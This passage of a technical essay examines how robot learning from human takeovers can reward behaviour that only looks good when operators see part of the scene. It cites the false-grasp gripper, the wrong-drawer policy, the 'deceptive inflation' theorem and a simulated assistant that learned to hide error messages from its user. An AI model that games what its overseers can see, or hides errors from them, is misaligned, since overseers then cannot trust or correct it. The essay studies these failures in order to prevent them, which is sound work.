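Training on takeovers could have the same result. Suppose the reward is −1 for a run with a takeover and 0 for any other run. Participants in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when progress stalled, so a slow path may draw more takeovers than a fast one. If operators take over in 10% of slow runs and 2% of fast, scraping runs, the average rewards are −0.10 and −0.02, and training favors the scraping path. These rates are made up, and nobody seems to have tested this with real operators.

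### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes work with DeepMind, gives a well-known example of this problem. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to their choices, trained the robot on it, and then showed people new clips.

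In one task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper in front of the object instead, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. This is much easier than picking the object up, so the robot probably came across the false grasp first. Once people preferred those clips, training made the movement more common.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, without changing the learning method. But somebody first had to notice that the grasps were false. The lines also wouldn't help with the cupboard, where the frame is completely hidden.

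Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a different remedy, which is to treat the approval as feedback on the grasp people believed they saw. In a later experiment they describe, a simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

The judge doesn't have to be a person. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images. They then tested the resulting policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

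| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening a different drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on the scores nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures while raising the success rate, so anyone who checked only the success rate would have thought the training was going well. In most of its other failures, the robot made little progress and scored poorly, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well. Training therefore turned some of the low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures.

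The wrong drawer was visible in this experiment's images, so the judge scored the runs poorly despite having the cue it needed. When Luo and colleagues rescored each run on altered images, with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original position, the increase nearly disappeared. The cupboard could produce the same misleading pattern, with the robot putting away more plates and needing fewer takeovers while the frame gets steadily worse.

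### When training rewards looking good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general result about this kind of failure. In their model, people compare two episodes of behavior after seeing only part of what happened. Four quantities matter:

- G is the true value of an episode.
- G_obs is the value a person expects the episode to have after seeing the recording.
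- J is the average of G over all the episodes a policy produces.
- J_obs is the average of G_obs over the same episodes.

A learning system designed on the false assumption that people saw everything will treat G_obs as the true value. With unlimited comparisons, it will give its highest ranking to the policies that maximize J_obs, which measures how good the behavior looks.

For each episode, people may overestimate the value by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) or underestimate it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of failure, each in comparison with the truly best policy:

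- **Deceptive inflation:** people overestimate the learned policy more on average, and it looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** people underestimate the learned policy less on average, but its true value is lower.

The theorem applies when the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

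For any policy, J_obs − J is by definition the average of E⁺ minus the average of E⁻. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its difference is larger. People must therefore overestimate the best-looking policy more than the truly best one, underestimate it less, or both.

The scraping path is a case of deceptive inflation because people overestimate it by 3, don't overestimate the slow path, and see the scraping path as better, at 10 against 9. "Deceptive" doesn't imply intent here, since the definition compares only averages.

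A more suspicious operator could prevent this. If the operator thinks the fast path scrapes something with probability q, the path looks worth 10 − 3q, which is more than 9 only if q is below one third. Lang and colleagues found a similar threshold in a simulation where a software assistant could hide error messages from the user. The assistant stopped hiding errors when the user's suspicion of a log with no messages reached exactly the level the theory predicted.

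But too much suspicion can lead to overjustification. Suppose another kitchen has a cupboard with no frame to scrape, so the fast path really is worth 10. If the operator still thinks there is a 50% chance of a scrape, they value the fast path at only 8.5. Training then selects the slow path, which is worth 9. The operator no longer underestimates the robot, but the robot wastes time keeping its arm in view.

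The result depends on several assumptions:

- The same episode always produces the same recording.
- People form beliefs about what happened and usually prefer the episode with the higher expected value, with random errors of a standard form.
- The system has unlimited comparisons.
- The policy has access to the full state of the world, including what people can't see.
- People judge each recording without knowing which policy produced it.

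The last assumption matters because an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaves and how the world responds could judge the policy correctly on average without watching. For example, an operator who knew that the robot always scraped the frame would value the path at 7. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

Some of the other assumptions also fail for real robots. A network can drop frames at random, and the policy's own sensors may not detect the scrape. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't choose as their model describes, though they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, and it doesn't apply if the hidden part of the scene doesn't affect which policy is best.

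### From comparisons to takeovers

The theorem concerns people who compare whole episodes, not people who decide whether to take over. Lang and colleagues leave other kinds of feedback for future work, and nobody seems to have proved an equivalent result for takeovers.

Part of the argument still applies. If a scraping run and a clean run look identical to the operator, the robot can't learn from takeovers to prefer the clean one. If a takeover-based method maximized J_obs, the same arithmetic would apply to the resulting policy.

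No one has yet proved that such methods maximize J_obs. An operator who compares two episodes shows which one looks better, but an operator who doesn't intervene shows at most that the episode looked acceptable. If the operator tolerates anything that looks worth at least 8, both paths in the cupboard example pass. EIL would push the cost of each below the threshold, but the lack of intervention alone wouldn't make the robot prefer the scraping path. Its choice could depend on its initial behavior, or on how often operators lose patience with the slow path and take over. Unlike comparisons, takeovers also interrupt the episode and show the robot what to do instead.

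The closest theory for takeovers comes from Pronovost and colleagues, who show that many policies, including bad ones, can avoid takeovers equally well. Their work also helps explain why a fault hidden from the supervisor differs from one missed through an ordinary lapse of attention. Suppose a supervisor should stop the robot at some step but misses such steps at random with probability p. The average penalty for the step shrinks from −1 to −(1 − p), which still discourages the behavior if p is less than 1. If the display always hides the fault, p is 1 and the penalty disappears.

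In simulations of a lunar lander, even frequent random misses did little harm to RIFT, a method that teaches a policy to avoid takeovers while keeping it close to its starting point. RIFT succeeded 99% of the time with no misses and 95% of the time when the simulated supervisor missed 99% of the steps at which it should have intervened. With the same increase in misses, the success rate of RLIF, which only teaches the policy to avoid takeovers, fell from 66% to 20%.

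A supervisor who randomly misses a mistake at 99% of steps still has about a 39% chance of catching one that lasts 50 steps. But if the display always hides the cupboard frame, the supervisor has no chance of seeing the robot scrape it. Staying close to the starting policy would help if that policy rarely scraped the frame, but if it already scraped the frame, RIFT would do little to stop it.

### Learning from takeovers that came late

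A cue that arrives or registers late can also lead to false approvals. The study of delayed takeovers by Zhu and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of the effect on training. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the expert to rate each takeover on this scale:

| Level | Situation when the expert takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 | The policy has made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly |
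| 2 | The policy has made a significant mistake. It will crash within 10 steps without help, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear chance to finish the task |
| 3 | The run will end in failure unless the expert acts immediately |
| 4 | The policy has already crashed, or the expert has taken over too late to save the run |

Human experts supervised a simulated car in three kinds of traffic. A run failed if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The trained policies failed at these rates:

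| Task | EIL | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Roundabout | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Intersection | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

On the highway, EIL's policy drove fastest and failed on every run. Zhu and colleagues explain that EIL favors states that don't lead to a takeover, so when a takeover comes late, EIL counts the early part of the mistake as good enough and becomes "overly optimistic."

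On the other two tasks, EIL failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger, which ignores silence altogether, so false approvals don't always outweigh the useful information in silence. On the highway, LfDI had the advantage of learning from extra runs that nobody supervised, in which the simulator automatically marked every crash as level 4. Without those runs, its failure rate was 0.50, well below the rates for EIL and HG-DAgger. A robot that scrapes a hidden frame wouldn't trigger such a label.

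In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, using the same amount of expert data each time but varying how late the takeovers came:

| Delay of takeovers | Average reward | Average number of terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

HG-DAgger never learns from periods when the operator doesn't intervene, so false approvals can't explain these results. Late takeovers also do harm by showing the policy how to escape a serious mistake but not how to avoid it. On data with a high delay, EIL did much worse than HG-DAgger, averaging 15.1 terminations.

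*TimelyDAgger* found the opposite in an experiment with a drawer, where later takeovers produced a better policy. This may be because a robot that fumbles a drawer can try again, so late takeovers give it useful practice, while a humanoid often can't recover from a fall.

On the driving tasks, the delay came from the human experts' slowness or patience. With the humanoid, it came from a program that intervened once its running total of errors passed a limit. Network latency, which caused none of the delay here, would also make takeovers late. But a steady latency shifts every takeover by about the same amount, so designers could allow for it by treating a few more steps as bad, whereas human lateness varies from one takeover to the next. The experts also had the whole scene in view, so the study doesn't show what happens when a cue never appears.

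### An expert who contradicts itself

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL with an inconsistent expert in a racing game, where the policy learned to steer from screen pixels. The expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so EIL labeled some bad situations as good and some good ones as bad.

EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice human might have a similar effect.

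The racing expert's mistakes went in both directions, so the labels conflicted and no policy could fit them all. A resulting plateau in training can at least alert the designers that something is wrong. A hidden scrape produces the same wrong label every time, so the policy can fit the labels perfectly, and its training results may look excellent while it learns to damage the cupboard.

In another simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the expert intervened. A very passive expert gave the policy so little correction that it failed to learn. An operator who cannot see the cupboard frame is in effect completely passive about it, even if attentive everywhere else.

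### Won't the damage show up eventually?

Hidden harm often becomes visible. If the robot's forearm pushes a glass off a shelf, the operator will see the glass fall and may take over. Training will then discourage whatever the robot did before the takeover.

Theory partly supports this reply. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action that draws no takeover itself should still be avoided if it leads to situations where a takeover is inevitable. Methods that learn long-term values can trace the takeover penalty back to such an action. With a typical discount of 1% per step, a takeover 40 steps later still counts for about two thirds of its full penalty. But for this to work, the policy's sensors would have to register some difference after the scrape, such as a glass standing closer to the edge.

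Tracing the penalty back can be difficult in practice. When Pronovost and colleagues made their simulated supervisor intervene 32 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell from 62% to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%.

EIL is more limited because it labels only a fixed number of steps as bad. Suppose the forearm nudges a glass toward the edge of the shelf at step 40, out of view. At step 80 the robot gently closes the cupboard door, the glass falls, and the operator takes over. If EIL labels the last 15 steps as bad, it labels steps 66 to 80. The nudge is still labeled good enough, and the robot learns to avoid closing the door.

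Occasional accidents may not change the robot's preference either. If one scrape in 20 knocks over a plate and prompts a takeover, the average penalty for the scraping path in the earlier example rises from 0.02 to about 0.07, still below the slow path's 0.10.

Some damage, such as a fine crack in a plate, may never prompt a takeover. The system could instead collect feedback later, when the consequences are clearer. *RLHS* (2025) makes a similar case for feedback from people who use AI systems, and criticizes the analysis by Lang and colleagues for leaving out what happens to users after the interaction ends. A home robot's owner might be the first to notice the worn cupboard frame, perhaps months later. By then, the training data could contain hundreds of scrapes labeled as good enough.

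## How can training data record what the operator could see?

An ordinary takeover log doesn't record what the operator could see. But the system's software already has much of this information, because it controls which images go to the operator, how much they are compressed and which sensor readings are left out. It would mostly need to save these details alongside the robot's own data.

### A record for each time step

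No published system seems to record everything an operator could see and use it to interpret non-intervention. The procedure below combines parts of several existing systems, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole. At each time step, the system would:

1. Save the images that the display actually showed, after compression and any privacy filter, with the time the camera captured each one and the time it appeared on the screen.
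2. Mark the areas around the robot that no displayed image showed, including those behind a load or the robot's own arm.
3. List the signals that the robot measured but the operator did not receive, such as contact force, motor load and planned motion.
4. Label the step approved, rejected or unknown.

It would also note whether anyone was on duty and which views they had open.

The robot's recordings can't replace the images displayed to the operator. *AgriChrono* (Jeong, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that an operator steers along rows of canola using a pan-tilt-zoom camera. The dataset contains images from two other cameras, so it doesn't show what the operator saw. The missing images aren't needed to reconstruct crops in three dimensions, which is the dataset's purpose, but anyone trying to interpret the operator's silence would need them.

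Saving the video that the operator saw would add little to the storage a dataset needs. Eighty of the sessions that Jeong and colleagues recorded last 5.2 hours in total and take up 6.8 terabytes, or about 1.3 terabytes an hour. A video stream of one megabit per second takes up less than half a gigabyte an hour.

Calculating how old each picture was requires the robot's clock and the operator's clock to agree. Khalil and Kwon synchronized the clocks in their driving simulation and logged the video and command delays separately. The maze study in *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* logged round-trip times for data but did not measure the full video delay, so the age of each picture can't be calculated from its logs.

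*Open TeleDex* (2025), a system for collecting demonstrations with robot hands, stores the original timestamps with each step, along with a flag showing whether they passed a check. Researchers can then filter out or down-weight badly synchronized steps. The check rejects data older than a set limit, with one second given as an example. That limit would be too lenient for interpreting an operator's silence, because an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second travels 0.5 meters in that time.

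*Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (Graves, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete record. Sixteen pairs of people each controlled two humanoids that lifted a crate together and turned it over. The system logged the stereo video, the delays, the readings from the robots' touch sensors, every touch or sound cue it sent, and which kinds of cue were switched on. A researcher could use these logs to check whether an operator received a touch cue at a given moment. The average video delay of 57 milliseconds is partly an estimate, because it includes assumed times for the camera and screen. The operators were driving the robots themselves, so the logs contain no cases where a researcher would have to interpret why someone watching a robot didn't intervene.

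### Approved, rejected or unknown

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) has no label for steps that the operator could not judge. A dataset could instead label each step as rejected, approved or unknown. A step would count as rejected if it came shortly before a takeover, much as in EIL. It would count as approved only if an operator was on duty, the display would have shown evidence of any problem, and the operator had time to respond but did not take over. Every other step would be unknown.

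The system has to wait before it labels a step as approved, so that the operator has time to see the step and object. In the earlier robot arm example, delay and reaction time add up to 0.95 seconds, which is 19 steps at 20 steps per second. If the connection fails, the 19 steps before the failure stay labeled as unknown, because the operator had no chance to object to them.

An operator may also be able to judge one hazard but not another. Suppose that, in the earlier 100-step episode with the mug rack, the robot's elbow is out of view during steps 36 to 45:

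| Steps | What happens | Label for collisions | Label for excessive grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–35 | The whole arm is in view | Approved | Unknown |
| 36–45 | The elbow is out of view and scrapes a glass | Unknown | Unknown |
| 46–70 | The whole arm is in view again | Approved | Unknown |
| 71–80 | The mug visibly slips and the operator takes over | Rejected | Rejected |

The takeover doesn't show which hazard prompted it, so steps 71 to 80 count as rejected for both hazards. If the system used a single label for all hazards, the missing force signal alone would make steps 1 to 70 unknown. That would prevent false approvals but also throw away good evidence about collisions.

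Software can combine a model of the robot's body with depth measurements to mark the areas the operator could not see. For example, it can record that the space beside the robot's elbow was hidden from the operator, even if it does not detect a glass there.

### How far silence lowers the risk

The three labels are a simplification, because a cue may be likely to reach the operator without being certain to. Bayes' rule gives the risk that a stretch of behavior was unsafe, given that nobody took over:

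P(unsafe | no takeover) = r(1 − vnt) / [r(1 − vnt) + (1 − r)s]

Here r is the risk beforehand and s is the share of safe stretches that pass without a takeover. As before, v is the chance that a cue is available, n is the chance that the operator notices it, and t is the chance that they then take over. However, v now describes a particular stretch instead of the whole log.

With the earlier illustrative values of r = 5%, s = 98% and n × t = 0.72:

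| Chance that a cue would have been available (v) | Risk after no takeover |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 4.0% |
| 0% | 5.1% |

When every cue is available, silence cuts the risk by more than two thirds. When none is available, the risk stays near 5%. (It rises slightly because the calculation assumes that operators sometimes take over needlessly in safe stretches but never by chance in unsafe ones.)

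If the operator could see a cue in 60% of stretches and not in the other 40%, an ordinary log gives an average risk of 3.0% for all silent stretches. A log that recorded what the operator could see would separate the silent stretches with a visible cue, where the risk is 1.5%, from those without one, where it is 5.1%.

The system should make this update once per stretch, not once per step. The experiments in *Q-OIL* suggest that people respond to the robot's progress over many steps, so their silence at neighboring steps is largely the same evidence. If the system treated three silent steps as independent evidence, its risk estimate would fall from 5% to about 0.1%, even with no new information.

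### Changing the "good enough" rule

EIL penalizes the cost function whenever it gives a silent step a cost above the threshold B. The simplest correction is to apply this penalty only to approved steps. A more gradual one is to multiply the penalty by the chance that an unsafe act would have drawn a takeover:

penalty = v × n × t × max(0, Q(s,a) − B)

If a scraping movement has a cost of 0.4 and B is 0, Spencer and colleagues' original rule gives a penalty of 0.4. The weight reduces it to 0.29 if a cue was certain to be available, 0.09 if there was a 30% chance of one, and zero if the scrape was completely hidden.

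However, a small weight may only postpone the mistake. Unless something counteracts it, even a weak penalty will reduce the cost of scraping to 0 after enough training. Designers could set weights below some minimum to zero, or train the cost function to predict the risk itself.

Removing a false approval also doesn't teach the robot that the behavior was wrong. In the cupboard example, the scraping path starts with a cost of 0.4 and the wider path with 0.6. If the hidden scrape has no effect on training, those costs stay the same and the robot keeps scraping the frame. Removing the approval only prevents training from strengthening the robot's preference for the scraping path.

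Designers would also need values for n and t, which they could estimate by planting faults in full view. Alternatively, they could calculate the whole weight with Korkmaz and Bıyık's takeover formula, replacing the true situation with what the operator could infer from the saved images.

### Modeling what the operator believed

Instead of giving less weight to feedback from a poor view, a system can try to interpret it. Lang and colleagues propose a correction for people who compare recordings of whole episodes. For each recording o, the system needs B(e | o), the probability that the person assigns to each episode e that could have produced it. The value the person sees in the recording is then:

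Σ B(e | o) × G(e)

where G(e) is the true value of the episode. Instead of attributing this value to the episode that actually happened, the corrected system looks for values of G that would explain the person's choices, given what they believed.

In the cupboard example, a clean run along the fast path is worth 10 and a scraping run is worth 7. Suppose the operator can't see the frame and thinks there is a 20% chance of a scrape. A recording of the fast path then looks worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. Suppose the system can infer this 9.4 by comparing the recording with the slow path, whose value of 9 it already knows. Even if it also knows about the 20%, several answers fit:

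| Value of a clean run | Value of a scraping run | What the robot would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | To avoid scraping |
| 9.4 | 9.4 | That scraping makes no difference |
| 9 | 11 | To scrape on purpose |

All three rows give an average of 9.4, so more comparisons of the same recordings can't distinguish them. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the values that some reward function could produce and that the person's beliefs would average out to zero. They also give an example in which some of the remaining answers lead to worse behavior than making no correction.

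A single recording with the frame in view could establish the value of a clean run. If the operator values a visible scrape at 7, a clean run must be worth 10. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest mixing a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

Lang and Forré develop a more practical version in which people think in terms of features, such as "the plate is on the shelf" or "the arm scraped something". If a scrape does equal harm wherever it happens, feedback on visible scrapes can show how harmful hidden ones are. The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that people believe they see are varied enough that weighted sums of them can reproduce every combination that can actually occur. The robot would still need some way to detect that its forearm was scraping the frame.

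Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations of a software assistant and a person whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, and the ordinary method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had left some ambiguity.

With real people, someone would have to estimate their beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in these estimates cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity.

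### Learning without trusting silence

Pronovost and colleagues take a different approach, which they call Robust Intervention Learning. The aim is to improve a policy without assuming that avoiding takeovers is enough to identify good behavior. Their algorithm, RIFT, has four steps:

1. Start with a policy that already knows something about the task, usually from demonstrations.
2. Run the policy until it finishes or the supervisor presses an emergency stop.
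3. Give each step a reward of −1 if it triggered a stop and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the policy to avoid stops while staying close to the starting policy, then repeat from step 2.

The update maximizes the average of:

Σ γ^t [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω D(π(s_t) ‖ π_0(s_t))]

Here φ is the chance of a stop and γ discounts later steps. D measures how much the new policy's choice of actions, π, differs from the starting policy's, π_0, and ω weights this difference. Among policies that avoid stops equally well, RIFT therefore favors the one most like the starting policy. Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, does not favor similarity to the starting policy, so it can produce a lander that never comes down.

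RIFT works well even when stops are late or randomly missed. It also tolerates many unnecessary stops. It succeeded 92% of the time when 80% of otherwise acceptable runs included an unnecessary stop, but only 61% of the time when 99% did.

RIFT has more trouble when the supervisor never reacts to a particular hazard. In one set of simulations, the supervisor checked only the lander's horizontal behavior, and RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground.

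How RIFT handles such a hazard depends on the starting policy. Pronovost and colleagues built a starting policy that had learned only from stops. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved it. They also prove that when several policies avoid stops equally well, no single rule for choosing among them can be right for every task.

The starting policy matters so much that demonstrations from someone standing beside the robot seem especially valuable. People who demonstrate through the operator's camera may themselves scrape the cupboard frame, because the camera doesn't show it. All these results come from simulated supervisors, so it isn't clear how well RIFT would work with real ones.

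### Checking the unknown steps

To find out what happened during an unknown step, the system needs evidence that the operator did not have. It has three main sources:

| Check | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with full sensor data | Storage and reviewers' time | Anything that no sensor recorded |
| Force and proximity checks | Sensors, calibration and a model of the surroundings | Harm below the alarm threshold and objects missing from the model |
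| A second observer on site | Another person's working hours, and some privacy in a home | Grip force, internal states and anything hidden from where they stand |

Replay is the most flexible because reviewers can look for problems that nobody anticipated. In the earlier example of 10,000 stretches, about 3,900 would be silent with no cue available. If each lasted 30 seconds, watching them all would take about 33 hours. Watching a random sample of 200 would take 100 minutes. If 5% were unsafe, the sample would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. This would show how serious the problem was, but reviewers still wouldn't know which of the other 3,700 or so stretches were unsafe.

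Replay works best when it includes a view the operator lacked. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of robots working alongside people, includes video from a camera to one side and from the robot's own cameras. Each camera records only ten images a second, so reviewers could still miss a brief contact. Reviewers could also rate how late each takeover came, as Zhu and colleagues' experts did.

Force and proximity checks can run automatically on every step. Graves and colleagues replayed their robots' movements in a simulated copy of the scene and counted a contact whenever any part of a robot came within 3 cm of the crate. This covers parts of the arm that have no touch sensors, but it also counts near misses as contacts. The simulation contained only the robots and the crate, so it would miss a scrape against anything else, such as a glass. The touch sensors on the robots' hands detect real contact,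 but they indicate its strength only roughly and don't measure force.

Designers would also need different force limits for different objects and tasks, because 20 newtons may be necessary on a jar lid but could crack a wine glass.

A second observer can prevent harm as well as record it. In the maze study, an experimenter watched the robot and stepped in when contact with a wall could have damaged it. The researchers let lesser contacts continue but logged them. If a log also records who stepped in, researchers can find problems that the remote operator missed or tolerated by looking for times when only the observer intervened. A second observer is expensive, so this is more practical for a sample of sessions than for everyday use, especially if remote operation is meant to avoid having someone on site.

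### Why unknown steps are still useful

Discarding every unknown step would skew the training data, because these steps are especially common when the robot reaches into cupboards, carries bulky loads or handles things that block its cameras.

Suppose a log contains 200 stretches of work inside cupboards. The operator takes over in 10 of them, 10 count as approved and 180 are unknown. If the designers discard the unknown stretches, half of the remaining cupboard data will be takeovers, although the operator took over in only 5% of the stretches. The robot could learn to treat cupboards as much more dangerous than they are, or it could become good at recovering from mistakes in them without learning to work in them normally.

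Giving the 10 approved stretches extra weight would restore the balance only if they resembled the other 180. They probably don't, since the operator may have had a clear view because those shelves were nearly empty.

A better option is to keep the unknown steps without treating them as approved. The robot can still use them to learn how doors swing and how plates slide, because those facts don't depend on anyone's judgment. Reviewers can focus on the kinds of work where unknown steps are most common, and add the ones they check to the approved or rejected data.
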